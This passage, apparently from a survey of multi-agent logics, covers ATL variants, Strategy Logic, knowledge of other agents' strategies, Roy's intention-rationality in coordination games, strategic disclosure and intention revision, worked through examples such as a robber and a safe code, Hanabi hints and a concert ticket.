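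CATL has no way to restore a deleted option, so what an agent can achieve may differ from what would be true after it committed to one of its strategies. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe an agent that can reach a state in which it is free to live or die. Committing to any strategy settles that choice in advance, so no commitment leads to a state in which the agent still has it. They compare this to game theory, where players reason before play begins.

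In *Alternating-time temporal logic with explicit strategies*, Walther, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) instead attach commitments to individual ability operators. In their logic, ATLES, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{a↦σ} φ means that A can guarantee φ given that a follows σ. Agent a must follow σ even if it belongs to A. The commitment carries over to a nested operator only if that operator repeats it; otherwise a is released. Troquard and Walther explain in *ATL with contexts* that an agent can even resume a commitment after a release, and that irrevocable strategies amount to requiring inner operators to repeat every outer commitment.

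In the rocket example, these logics give different truth values to the claim that agent 3 keeps the tank empty forever by staying idle, yet at every moment can ensure that the tank is full a moment later. The table shows the natural way to write this claim in each logic and its truth value at the start.

| Logic | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G(empty ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X full) | True, since the inner ⟨⟨3⟩⟩ chooses afresh |
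| IATL | ⟨⟨3⟩⟩G(empty ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X full) | False, since a strategy that keeps the tank empty never fills it |
| CATL | C_3(idle, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(empty ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X full)) | False, since the model no longer contains refuelling |
| ATLES | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩_{3↦idle} G(empty ∧ ⟨⟨3⟩⟩_{3↦idle} X full) | False, but true if the inner operator omits the commitment |
| ATL with intentions | (str_3 idle)⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(empty ∧ (str_3 any)⟨⟨3⟩⟩X full) | True, since agent 3 can still revise its intention |

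Removing options suits a controller that engineers install once and never change, which is one of Ågotnes and colleagues' examples. It suits agents with intentions less well, because an agent that intends to stay idle can still refuel. To determine whether that agent could have prevented a delay, we need a logic that represents what it intends separately from what it can do.

Revisable intentions also let Jamroga and colleagues reason about a change of plan halfway through. Suppose b owns assets in a company a. The formula

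(str_b hold)⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (str_b any)⟨⟨a⟩⟩G solvent

means that if b holds on to the assets for now, a can reach a point from which it can stay solvent even if b then sells. What the logic lacks is any account of when b should change its mind. Cohen and Levesque's agents drop a goal when they believe it achieved or impossible, but ATL with intentions has no beliefs, and an intention lasts until another operator in the formula replaces it.

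### Strategies as variables

All these formulas test strategies that already have names. To express that a strategy is a best response to anything the opponent may do, CATL needs a conjunction with one part for each of the opponent's named strategies. Jamroga and colleagues admit that their logic cannot express the supposition that a coalition intends some equilibrium strategy without specifying which.

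Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced Strategy Logic in 2007. In *A Look Back at Strategy Logic* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2026), they recall that earlier game logics covered strict competition and strict cooperation, while they wanted to express equilibria between players whose aims only partly conflict. In Strategy Logic, ∃ and ∀ quantify over strategies, not paths. If φ(x, y) means that φ is true on the single path produced when player 1 follows strategy x and player 2 follows strategy y, then ATL's ⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y).

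Let W₁ and W₂ be the two players' goals. The claim that an equilibrium exists is then:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ [∀y₁ (W₁(y₁, x₂) → W₁(x₁, x₂)) ∧ ∀y₂ (W₂(x₁, y₂) → W₂(x₁, x₂))]

There are strategies x₁ and x₂ such that, if player 1 could achieve W₁ by switching to another strategy y₁ while player 2 kept to x₂, then player 1 already achieves W₁ by playing x₁ against x₂. The same holds for player 2, with the roles reversed.

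The robber is player 1, with the goal of opening the safe, and the banker is player 2, with the goal of keeping it shut. If the banker sets the code first and the robber sees it, the formula is true. The robber's strategy is to type what he sees, and the banker cannot gain by changing his strategy because he fails whatever code he sets. If they choose simultaneously, the formula is false, because the banker would do better to switch when the digits match, and the robber would when they differ.

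The simultaneous game has an equilibrium if both players may choose at random with equal odds, but strategies in Strategy Logic are deterministic. Chatterjee and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason they restricted the original logic to two players who take turns.

In *Reasoning About Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) extended it to any number of agents acting simultaneously, though still with deterministic strategies. They separate choosing a strategy from giving it to an agent. The quantifier ∃x picks a strategy, and the binding (a, x) makes agent a follow it. Two agents can then share a strategy, as in ∃x (1, x)(2, x) X alive. For Herzig and Lorini's plant, which survives only if exactly one of two people waters it, this formula is false because under any shared strategy either both water it or neither does. With separate variables, ∃x ∃y (1, x)(2, y) X alive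 is true. A new binding inside a temporal operator changes one agent's strategy partway through while the others keep theirs.

Whether equilibria require such quantifiers is less clear than the usual motivation suggests. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) repeats the common view that ATL* cannot represent Nash equilibria without them. According to *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018), ATL* can be used to reason about equilibria, but only up to bisimilarity, meaning it cannot distinguish two models whose moves match step by step.

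Strategy Logic takes much more computation to check than ATL. It also has no counterpart to the intention relation. Like (str_a σ), a binding expresses the assumption that an agent follows a strategy, but the model does not specify which strategy the agent has adopted.

### From plan libraries to strategies and back

Software agents written in BDI programming languages draw their strategies from a library of plans. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) adapts ATLES so that these libraries replace named strategies. Each plan specifies a single action for pursuing a goal, and applies when the agent has that goal and believes the plan's condition. A strategy is rational if the agent always acts on a plan that currently applies to one of its unachieved goals, and does nothing when no plan applies. The agent does not have to choose the best plan, as rationality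 in game theory would require.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ means that coalition A can guarantee φ when certain agents, inside or outside A, have the plans listed in ω and the goals listed in ϱ, and behave rationally in this sense. All other agents may do anything physically possible.

In Yadav and Sardina's example, two players compete for gold at location C. The depot is at B, next to C, where our player starts, and the opponent starts at A, on the far side of B. With plans for navigating, collecting and depositing, our player moves to C, picks up the gold, returns and drops it at the depot before the opponent can interfere. Without the plans for collecting, the opponent may win, although our player is still physically able to pick up gold. The formula

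⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ

tests for this gap. It is false when a coalition could physically achieve φ but lacks the plans or the goals to do so.

Yadav and Sardina also state that giving coalition members more plans or goals never reduces what the coalition can achieve, but there are exceptions under their own definitions. An agent with no applicable plan must stand still, so it can guarantee that it stays where it is. If we give it the goal of being elsewhere and a plan for getting there, it has to leave. The logic also assumes that every agent sees the whole state, so it does not cover the robber who cannot see the code.

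*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from formulas to plans. The user writes a goal as an ATL formula, and a tool called ATLantis uses a model checker to find a strategy that achieves it. The tool turns the strategy into a plan in AgentSpeak, a BDI language designed by Rao, and repeats the process for every state of information the agent might be in.

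The test case is a game on a grid of four rows and three columns. Two agents start at random positions and must mine a treasure together, and each may mine only once. For its own position and for its partner's, an agent may consider any non-empty set of rows and any non-empty set of columns possible. There are 15 such sets of rows and 7 of columns, which gives (15 × 7)² = 11,025 plans for one agent. ATLantis generated the results in just under five minutes. In a sample run both agents reached the treasure and mined it, though at one point an agent's plan was to walk into the edge of the grid.

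These plans are not guaranteed to work, because for this game Léveillé had the tool skip the search for uniform strategies. A plan can therefore begin with an action that suits only some of the positions the agent considers possible, which was also the robber's problem. In practice, it helps that the agents look around after every move. Whenever their beliefs change, they drop all their intentions and select a new plan, so most intentions last for a single step and serve few of the functions Bratman assigned to them.

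ATLantis also generates each agent's plans separately, so when several joint strategies would succeed, the two agents may follow different ones, and an agent that mines a moment too early wastes its only attempt. An agent's plans also cannot account for what its partner does not know, because the model checker allows uncertainty for only one agent at a time and assumes the other knows everything.

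## Knowing what other agents will do, from 2006

Before the banker sets the code, a robber who will not see it has no winning uniform strategy, because the banker may set the digit the robber does not type. Suppose the banker intends to set the code to 0. Jamroga and colleagues introduced the operator (str_b set 0), which removes every path on which the banker sets it to 1. The robber's strategy "wait, then type 0" now has one outcome path, from the start through code 0 to the open safe. The strategy is uniform because the robber types 0 in both of the states he cannot tell apart.

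The banker's intention makes the strategy a winning one, but the robber can identify that strategy only if he knows the intention. To represent this, we can split the start into two states, one where the banker intends 0 and one where he intends 1. A robber who cannot tell these states apart needs a single strategy that wins from both, and none exists. If he can tell them apart, he knows which strategy wins in each, so he has ability de re before the code exists.

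The robber's knowledge must also carry over to the next moment. Once the code is 0, he cannot tell by looking whether it is 0 or 1. If his ability depended only on what he sees, typing 0 would also have to work when the code was 1. It doesn't, so he would lose the ability he had a moment earlier. A logic of such cases must therefore let him rule out states because he knows another agent's plan.

### Where to have dinner

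In a 2006 paper, later published as *Intentions and plans in decision and game theory* (2008), Martin van Hees and Olivier Roy observed that rational choice theory refers to actions, strategies, information, outcomes and preferences, but not intentions. In *Thinking before Acting* (2008), Roy then studied what intentions add when several agents choose at the same time.

Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed to have dinner but have forgotten where. They can each go to the restaurant at the harbour or the one at the station, and they like both equally as long as they meet. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium, so they can't use the payoffs or the usual notion of equilibrium to choose between the two.

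Roy requires agents to intend only outcomes they like best among those they can rationally expect, which here are the two equilibria. Ann may therefore intend to meet at the harbour, to meet at the station, or just to meet. Roy calls an agent *intention-rational* if its chosen action could still lead to at least one outcome it intends. If Ann and Bob both intend to meet at the harbour and are intention-rational, they meet there. But if Bob intends only to meet Ann somewhere, he could go to either restaurant. He needs to know which one she intends and that she will act on her intention.

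Now suppose both prefer the harbour, where each gets 2, to the station, where each gets 1. In experiments, people overwhelmingly choose the better option in such "Hi-Lo" games. Standard game theory does not rule out the station, since going there is still the best response to someone who goes there. Under Roy's requirement, though, Ann and Bob can intend only to meet at the harbour. If both are intention-rational, they will meet, even if each has doubts about what the other intends.

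This result depends mostly on the requirement, which replaces the question of why people choose the better meeting with the question of why they intend it. Roy defends the requirement as a revision of what counts as rational for agents who plan. The psychologist Andrew Colman and the economist Michael Bacharach had instead proposed that people choose as if others could foresee their choice and respond to it. Players also choose the harbour under their proposal, but Roy objects that the players have no grounds for assuming such foresight.

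Neither Ann nor Bob can bring about the dinner alone. On Bratman's view, Ann should therefore form the intention that they meet only if she knows that Bob would adopt it too if he learned of hers. Roy shows that this condition is not necessary for successful coordination in Hi-Lo games. It is also not sufficient, because it is conditional and so holds trivially if Ann knows that Bob has not learned what she intends.

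Roy's requirement prevents coordination when agents' preferences diverge. If Ann prefers to meet at the harbour and Bob at the station, each must intend their own favourite, so they go to different places. Roy offers a more general theorem for such cases, in which agents coordinate if they all intend to coordinate, their more specific intentions are compatible, and those intentions are "effectively convergent". But effective convergence means that the agents achieve a shared aim whenever they share it and their specific intentions are compatible. The theorem therefore follows from the definitions and does not explain how Ann and Bob come to have compatible intentions.

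### Ruling out options

Bratman held that intentions also filter the options an agent considers. Roy models this with an operation called *cleaning*, in which each agent discards every action that cannot lead to an outcome it intends. All agents do this at the same time, give up any intended outcomes that are no longer reachable, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose Ann intends to meet at the harbour and Bob intends to meet Ann at either restaurant. In the first round Ann discards the station, while Bob keeps both options. A meeting at the station is now impossible, so in the second round Bob discards the station too, which leaves only dinner at the harbour.

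Cleaning can also leave an agent with no options. Suppose Ann intends to dine with Bob at the harbour, and Bob intends to dine at the harbour while Ann is at the station. Both discard the option of going to the station, so the only remaining outcome is that both go to the harbour. Bob does not intend that outcome, so he has to discard his last option in the next round, even though each agent's intention was achievable at the start. Roy (2009), in *Intentions and interactive transformations of decision problems*, stresses that this problem does not arise for a single agent, and that the conditions for avoiding it require each agent to consider what the others intend.

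One remedy is for agents to keep any action that could lead to an outcome somebody intends. If every agent intends at least one achievable outcome, cleaning never removes all options, and a single round is enough. However, this remedy settles less. In the last example, Ann keeps the station as an option because it could lead to an outcome Bob intends, and the conflict between them remains.

Intentions can also make differences between options irrelevant. If Ann intends only to have dinner with Bob, taking the tram and taking the bus serve her intention in exactly the same circumstances. Roy lets her treat them as one means and pick either. This too can harm others. If Bob intends to share the bus ride with her, she defeats his intention by taking the tram.

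### Announcing that people act on their intentions

Cleaning assumes that Bob knows what Ann intends, but does not represent his knowledge. *A dynamic-epistemic hybrid logic for intentions and information changes in strategic games* (Roy 2009) represents this knowledge explicitly. A state in this logic records what every agent has chosen, before anyone has seen the others' choices. Each agent a has an intention operator I_a besides the usual knowledge operator K_a. The formula I_a φ, "a intends φ", is true when φ is true at every state compatible with a's intentions.

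An agent's intentions must be compatible with at least one state. Agents know their own choices and intentions but may be unsure of other agents'.

The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful public announcement of φ, which deletes every state where φ is false. If some of the states compatible with an agent's intentions remain, its intentions narrow to those. If none remain, every state left in the model becomes compatible, so the agent no longer intends anything in particular. Roy gives a complete set of axioms, including rules for rewriting any formula with announcements as one without them.

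If both agents' intentions are common knowledge, the dinner example now becomes a sequence of announcements. Announcing that Ann is intention-rational deletes the states where she goes to the station, and Bob's intention narrows to meeting at the harbour. Announcing that Bob is intention-rational then deletes the state where he goes to the station. Roy proves a general equivalence between cleaning and announcement when intentions are common knowledge, but the theorem uses a weaker announcement, which states only that at least one agent is intention-rational. That announcement would delete nothing here, because Bob's intention is compatible with both of his options.

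When agents are unsure of each other's intentions, this weaker announcement can make itself false. In an artificial example, Ann and Bob have both chosen the harbour. Ann's intentions are compatible with two states, one with her at the harbour and Bob at the station, and one with both at the station. Bob's are compatible with the state where he is at the harbour and Ann is at the station, and with the state where both are at the station. Both agents are therefore intention-rational. But each agent's intentions differ from state to state, and neither agent is intention-rational at the two states where they dine apart, so the announcement deletes those states. The only remaining state compatible with either agent's intentions has both at the station. Since both have chosen the harbour, neither is intention-rational any more.

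Roy proves that this cannot happen when intentions are common knowledge. Without common knowledge, repeating the announcement leads after finitely many steps to a model where the announced statement is true at every state. A stronger condition is that an agent's intentions are *knowledge-consistent*, meaning that it intends nothing it knows to be false. After a public announcement that at least one agent meets this condition, at least one agent meets it at every remaining state, so repeating the announcement changes nothing.

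### Who knows whose strategy

Logics that combine knowledge with strategies over many steps must specify whether agents know which strategies the others are following, a choice that is easy to overlook in Roy's one-step games. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) find that most work adopts either *uninformed* semantics, in which agents know nothing of each other's strategies, or *informed* semantics, in which all strategies are common knowledge.

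The last formula in the table belongs to epistemic Strategy Logic, which adds knowledge operators to Strategy Logic. The formula means that for every strategy y of the banker's, the robber has a uniform strategy x such that, when both follow these strategies, the robber knows that the safe will open.

| Formula | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: K_r X code 0 | False | True |
| After the banker's move: K_r code 0 | False | True |
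| At the start: ∀y ∃x (b, y)(r, x) K_r F open | False | True |

Without the K_r, the last formula would be true under both semantics, because for each of the banker's strategies the robber has a uniform strategy that happens to win.

Under informed semantics, the banker also knows that the robber knows the code. A real banker would then choose a different code. But in these logics the strategies are already fixed when we evaluate what agents know, so the banker's knowledge does not make him reconsider.

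Neither semantics fits a robber who has secretly learned the banker's plan. An earlier version of Strategy Logic with knowledge can describe this robber, because it lists, for each agent, the other agents whose strategies that agent knows. Sierra Miranda and Studer extend these lists to knowledge about knowledge. Their models contain an *information perspective*, a set of sequences of agents. If the set contains rb, the robber knows the banker's strategy, and if it contains brb, the banker knows that the robber knows it. A strategy is common knowledge only if the set contains every such sequence, however long.

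A state consists of everyone's strategies, an information perspective and the history so far. K_a φ is true when φ is true at every state that meets these conditions:

- The agents whose strategies a knows, including a itself, have the same strategies there as at the actual state.
- Everything a knows about who knows whose strategy is still the case.
- The history looks the same to a at every step.
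- The history is one in which the agents whose strategies a knows have followed them.

After the banker sets the code to 0, the robber cannot distinguish the actual history from the one in which the banker set it to 1. But if the robber knows that the banker's strategy is to set 0, the last condition rules out the second history, so the robber knows that the code is 0.

Negative introspection fails in this logic, because the second condition preserves what an agent knows about strategies but not what it fails to know. An uninformed robber therefore considers it possible that he is informed. Negative introspection holds again when all strategies are common knowledge. Strategies also need not be uniform, so a robber whose strategy is "type whatever the code is" would know that the safe will open even if he doesn't know the code. This matters little for the logic's own examples, because it has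 no operator for ability. But Sierra Miranda and Studer hope to extend it to Strategy Logic, where non-uniform strategies would bring back ATEL's problem.

### A hint meant for someone else

Sierra Miranda and Studer apply their logic to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they must play cards in ascending order, starting from 1, and they may give each other only a few hints.

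In a simplified position, player a sees that b has a 1 and c has a 2. Player a could tell b about the 1, and b would play it. A better move is to tell c about the 2. If b works out that a would do this only because b has a 1, b plays the 1 and c can then play the 2, so one hint leads to two cards being played.

Suppose a's strategy is to tell c about the 2 if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1. Suppose also that b has a 1 and hears a's hint to c. Two histories look the same to b, one where b has a 1 and one where b does not but a gave c the hint anyway. If b knows a's strategy, b can rule out the second history and so knows that b has a 1. If b does not know the strategy, b learns nothing about b's own cards from the hint.

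Player a must also be able to count on this inference before giving the hint:

| What the players know about a's strategy | Will b know about the 1 after the hint? | Does a know this beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| b does not know it | No | No |
| b knows it, but a does not know that b does | Yes | No |
| b knows it, and a knows that b does | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the hint would work, but a cannot safely give it. This resembles the case of the robber who has a winning strategy without knowing that it wins, except that here a does not know what another player knows.

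Some tasks need every level of knowledge about strategies. Suppose two agents, a and b, must agree on 0 or 1, and both values are available. Agent a chooses the smaller number but does not announce its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that it is common knowledge that a chose 0 if and only if a's strategy is common knowledge. They conclude that consensus requires common knowledge of strategies. But the proof depends on a's choice being hidden. If it were common knowledge that b could see the choice, the choice would be common knowledge even if b had never known the strategy.

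### Ability that depends on another's plans

Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, an essay adapted from an earlier work, builds knowledge of others' intentions into a kind of ability. Werner represents what an agent knows about another's plans as the set of strategies the other might be following. The set has one member if the agent knows the plan exactly, and contains all the other's strategies if the agent knows nothing. The definition is then:

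Agent a has *coordinative ability* to achieve φ if a has a strategy such that φ is true on every history compatible both with that strategy and with what a knows about the others' plans.

Without the others' plans, coordinative ability reduces to ordinary ability. Werner's strategies assign actions to states of information, so they are uniform by definition. The robber has the coordinative ability to open the safe if he knows that the banker will set 0, but not if he thinks the banker might also set 1.

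In Werner's example, Henry loves Sue and knows that she will be at a chess match at ten the next morning, so he is able to meet her. Sue does not like Henry and would stay away if she knew his plan. Because she does not know it, she lacks the coordinative ability to avoid him. Henry's ability to meet her therefore also depends on her not knowing his plan.

Werner speaks of an agent's "knowledge or expectations", and the definition does not require the expectations to be correct. A robber who wrongly expects the code to be 0 therefore has the coordinative ability to open the safe, although typing 0 will send him to jail. Excluding this case requires that the strategies he considers possible include the banker's actual strategy.

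### Revealing a move on purpose

Sue would want to keep her plans from Henry, but an agent can also gain by revealing what it will do. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) analyse games in which two players take turns. Player A does not know whether B is rational, so A chooses the move whose lowest possible payoff for A is highest. Player B knows that A reasons this way and may truthfully reveal some of B's future moves.

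In their simplest game, A moves left or right and B replies. A gets 0 or 2 after left and 1 or 3 after right, depending on B's reply. B's preferred reply gives A 2 and B 3 after left, and A 3 and B 2 after right. The first two rows of the table are Artemov and Prud'homme's cases, and the third follows from the same rule.

| What B reveals | A's guarantee on the left | A's guarantee on the right | A moves | A gets | B gets |
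|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | Right | 3 | 2 |
| The reply to left | 2 | 1 | Left | 2 | 3 |
| Both replies | 2 | 3 | Right | 3 | 2 |

When B reveals the reply to left, A's guaranteed payoff rises from 1 to 2, but the payoff A actually gets falls from 3 to 2.

A disclosure changes A's choice only if it rules out the worst outcome of the move with the lower guarantee. If we swap A's two payoffs on the left, B's intended reply there gives A 0. Revealing that reply rules out the better outcome, so the guarantee on the left stays at 0 and A still moves right.

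In longer games B may need to reveal several moves. Artemov and Prud'homme call a path possible if, once A knows B's moves along it, at each of A's turns following the path guarantees A strictly more than deviating. B can bring about any possible path by revealing B's moves along it. If each player moves n times and always has two options, this takes at most n disclosures, although the game has 4ⁿ outcomes. In one game with two moves each, two disclosures raise A's guarantee for going left to 9, compared with 6 for going right, and lead A to an outcome where B gets 15.

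Despite this result, B cannot steer A to every outcome in every game. In another game, 16 outcomes are worth 0 to 15 to A, in order from left to right, and possible paths end only at those worth 10, 11, 14 and 15. No disclosure along a path can make A move left at the beginning, because moving right always guarantees A more.

B's influence in the simplest game also depends on A not knowing how B would reply to a move right. If A knew B's preferences and knew that B would act on them, A could predict both replies and would move right. A therefore does worse knowing part of B's strategy than knowing all or none of it. Sierra Miranda and Studer's logic cannot represent this partial knowledge, because in it an agent knows either another agent's whole strategy or nothing specific about it. Werner's sets of strategies can represent it. After the disclosure, A considers two strategies possible for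 B, which have the same reply to left but different replies to right.

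## Revising intentions and separating them from side effects, from 2007

An agent can rely on another agent's plan only as long as the other agent keeps it. Cohen and Levesque's theory and Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies specify when an agent may drop a single intention, but not which intentions it should have after it learns something new or adopts a plan that conflicts with its other plans. The classical logics of intention also wrongly require an agent that intends one statement to intend every logically equivalent statement.

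### Beliefs that depend on intentions

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how beliefs should change, known as AGM after their initials. Its postulates require an agent to accept new information, to stay consistent if it can, and to give up old beliefs only when the new information contradicts them. In *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007), van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge observed that hardly anyone had studied the revision of intentions in this way.

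One difficulty is that intentions depend on beliefs and also produce new ones. Someone who intends to visit Paris in spring expects to be there, and may book theatre tickets on that assumption. Drew McDermott's Little Nell problem, from 1982, shows how this can go wrong. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley plans to free her before the train comes. Since he expects to carry out his plan, he believes that Nell will be safe. He then concludes that she does not need rescuing and drops the plan.

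Van der Hoek and his co-authors separate *strong* beliefs, which do not depend on what the agent intends, from *weak* beliefs, which assume that the agent carries out its intentions. Dudley strongly believes that Nell will die unless somebody frees her. He only weakly believes that she will be safe, so this belief does not remove his reason to free her.

Later theories use the same distinction between strong and weak beliefs to limit how beliefs and intentions affect each other. Learning a new fact changes an agent's strong beliefs and may make an intention impossible to achieve, but adopting a new intention changes only weak beliefs, because deciding to do something is not evidence about how the world works.

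### Two databases

*Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (Shoham, 2009) treats revising intentions as a database problem. A planning program stores its beliefs in one database and its intended actions in another, and the task is to keep the two consistent as entries change. An intention is an action with a time attached, such as "buy a ticket at noon". Shoham later traced the success of a calendar company, which Google bought in 2015, to this paper.

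Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham turned the proposal into postulates in 2010. They call the databases *coherent* if the agent's beliefs allow the preconditions of all its intended actions to be true together. When a new intention arrives, the agent follows these rules:

- The databases must be coherent afterwards.
- If the new intention is coherent with the agent's beliefs, the agent adopts it, even at the expense of older intentions.
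- If it is coherent with the older intentions as well, the agent keeps them all.
- The agent adopts no other intentions.

When a new fact arrives, the agent first revises its beliefs in the AGM way and then drops intentions where necessary to restore coherence.

Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues showed that the axioms for the theory's underlying logic of action and time were incomplete and that its definition of coherence was too weak. For example, suppose Theo has $5 and intends to buy a $5 ticket at noon and a $5 drink at one o'clock. If he buys nothing, he has $5 at both times, so the preconditions of both purchases can be true together. The definition therefore counts his intentions as coherent, although he cannot afford both purchases.

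The stronger definition requires a possible course of events in which the agent performs all its intended actions and each action's precondition is true at the time of the action. A fuller theory from 2020, which Icard and Pacuit helped to write, uses this definition and expresses the preconditions of whole sequences of actions, so Theo can no longer plan to spend the same $5 twice. It also covers repeated revisions.

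Van Zee and his co-authors also proved that an agent who satisfies their postulates behaves as if it ranked the ways the world might be and used a fixed rule to choose which intentions to keep. The postulates allow many such rules, so they do not determine whether Theo should give up the ticket or the drink.

### A concert and five dollars

These theories assume that the outcome of each action is certain. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes, and to intentions such as "apply for jobs until I succeed" that do not specify an action and a time. In its example, Theo intends to hear an obscure band tomorrow, and he can either go to the ticket office today or stay at home and hope that the venue posts him a free ticket.

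| What Theo does today | Chance of hearing the band, as he first believes | Chance after he learns that the band is famous |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the ticket office | At least 90% | At most 1% |
| Stays at home | At most 1% | At most 1%, if he keeps this belief |

An intention is now coherent with Theo's beliefs if, in at least one environment that fits those beliefs, he has a strategy with more than a 5% chance of achieving it. The designer chooses this threshold.

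Suppose first that Theo forms a new intention to buy a $5 drink tomorrow. He can do this and still hear the band only if he gets a free ticket. The two intentions would be coherent with a threshold of zero, but are not with a threshold of 5%. Under the postulates, a new intention that is coherent by itself always takes priority, so Theo must give up the concert for the drink, however much he was looking forward to the band.

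Now suppose instead that a friend phones to tell Theo that the band has become an international sensation overnight. The new belief forces out the old intention as follows:

1. The news contradicts what Theo believed about the ticket office, so he drops that belief and accepts that going there gives him at most a 1% chance.
2. Staying at home also gives him at most a 1% chance, so no strategy reaches 5%. Hearing the band is no longer coherent with his beliefs.
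3. The postulates require his revised intentions to be coherent with his revised beliefs, provided that any new intention is. He has no new intention here, so this proviso is met.
4. He must therefore abandon the intention to hear the band.

Motamed and colleagues treat this result as a consequence of the news and their postulates alone, but step 2 also relies on Theo's old belief about free tickets. The postulates do not require him to keep that belief, because an agent can satisfy them and still discard all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts any of them. If Theo were such an agent, he would no longer have any view on how likely a free ticket was. Some environments that fit his beliefs would then give him a good chance if he stayed at home, and the postulates would require him to *keep* his intention. Whether a new belief forces an agent to drop an intention therefore depends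 on which old beliefs the agent keeps.

### Intending, trying, succeeding and knowing

An agent can keep an intention until the moment of action and still fail. Lorini and Herzig's *A Logic of Intention and Attempt* (2008) therefore treats trying as a separate step. If an agent intends to perform an action now, it tries to, and the attempt succeeds if the action's preconditions are true. If the keypad is jammed, the robber tries to type 0 but does not type it. If the keypad works but the code is 1, he types 0 but does not open the safe.

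Jan Broersen's *Making a Start with the Stit Logic Analysis of Intentional Action* (2011) looks at results. It distinguishes what an agent's choice actually guarantees, what the agent knows that its choice guarantees, and what the agent brings about intentionally. Whatever an agent does intentionally, it also does knowingly, but the converse fails. Four versions of the robber's story separate these notions:

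| What the robber does | Intends the safe to open? | Tries to open it? | Opens it? | Opens it knowingly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types a code he has learned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses, and is right | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guesses, and is wrong | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Types a code he knows, only to silence an alarm | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Under Broersen's principle, the robber who guesses the right digit does not open the safe intentionally, even though he intended it to open. This is stricter than the ordinary use of "intentionally". Broersen also considers weaker requirements, such as belief instead of knowledge, which allow an agent to act intentionally and fail. In a second paper from 2011, he defines an attempt as the choice that the agent thinks is most likely to succeed. A robber who thinks both digits are equally likely to work is therefore attempting to open the safe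 whichever one he types.

In the last row, the open safe is a side effect. Suppose we say that an agent intentionally brings about whatever its choice guarantees in every possible world of a certain set. For Broersen's principle to hold, this set must include every world the agent cannot rule out. It may also include others, such as one where the code silences the alarm but the safe stays shut. In that case the robber opens the safe knowingly but not intentionally. Rao and Georgeff likewise included a world with a painless filling, so that the dentist's patient does not intend the pain.

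Herzig and Lorini make the opposite assumption in a stit logic with knowledge and goals. As under Cohen and Levesque's realism, a robber who knows that the safe will open must want it to open, even if he cares only about the alarm.

The logic is more useful for a notion that involves neither intention nor knowledge. A coalition could have prevented a result if the result is true and the other agents' choices did not guarantee it. If both people in the plant example water the plant, it dies, and each could have prevented its death, though neither wanted or foresaw it.

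### What an agent is trying to decide

Under all of these devices, an agent who intends one statement must also intend any other that is true in exactly the same worlds. One of Motamed and colleagues' postulates requires the agent to revise an intention the same way however it is worded. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that agents do distinguish between such statements in what they intend. A logic is *hyperintensional* if it can distinguish statements that are true in the same worlds.

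In one example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment lowers the risk to 50%. By agreeing to it, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance. In another, a citizen of a monarchy intends to pay her taxes, which the monarch always spends on official ceremonies. She knows that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are true in the same worlds, yet she need not intend the ceremonies.

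Ignorance cannot explain these cases, because both people know about the equivalence. For the same reason, it would not help to limit intentions to what an agent is aware of. Khaitovich and Özgün appeal to control instead: people intend only what they believe they control, and the citizen does not control what the monarch buys. To represent this, they add three things to the usual possible worlds:

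- A set of decision problems, such as "How should I treat this tooth?" Any problems can be combined into a larger one that has them as parts.
- For each basic fact p, a set s(p) of the problems that bringing about p would at least partly solve. If p helps to solve a problem, it also helps to solve any larger problem that contains it.
- For each world w, the problem f(w) that the agent is trying to solve there.

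A statement and its negation belong to the same problems. An "and" or "or" statement belongs to a problem only if both of its parts do. The operator for intention then has this clause:

I φ is true at w if and only if φ is true in every world where the agent's intentions at w are satisfied, and f(w) is in s(φ).

The dentist's patient is deciding how to treat her tooth. In every world where her intentions are satisfied, she has a filling and is in pain. The filling helps solve her problem but the pain does not, so she intends only the filling. Unlike Rao and Georgeff's solution, this one does not require a world without pain. A single world is enough for a counterexample, because if p and q are both true there and only p belongs to the agent's problem, the agent intends p without intending q.

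An agent's intentions therefore need not include everything that follows from them, or everything equivalent to them, even when the agent knows of the connection. Three principles remain:

| Principle | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| I φ → ¬I ¬φ | An agent does not intend both a statement and its negation |
| (I φ ∧ I ψ) ↔ I(φ ∧ ψ) | An agent intends two things together exactly when it intends each of them |
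| If ψ → φ is true in every world, I ψ is true, and φ belongs to the agent's problem, then I φ | An agent intends those consequences of its intentions that bear on what it is deciding |

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein had already linked intentions to decision problems in 2023, but they represented a problem as a way of dividing the worlds into possible solutions. As a result, two basic facts that are true in the same worlds always belong to the same problems.

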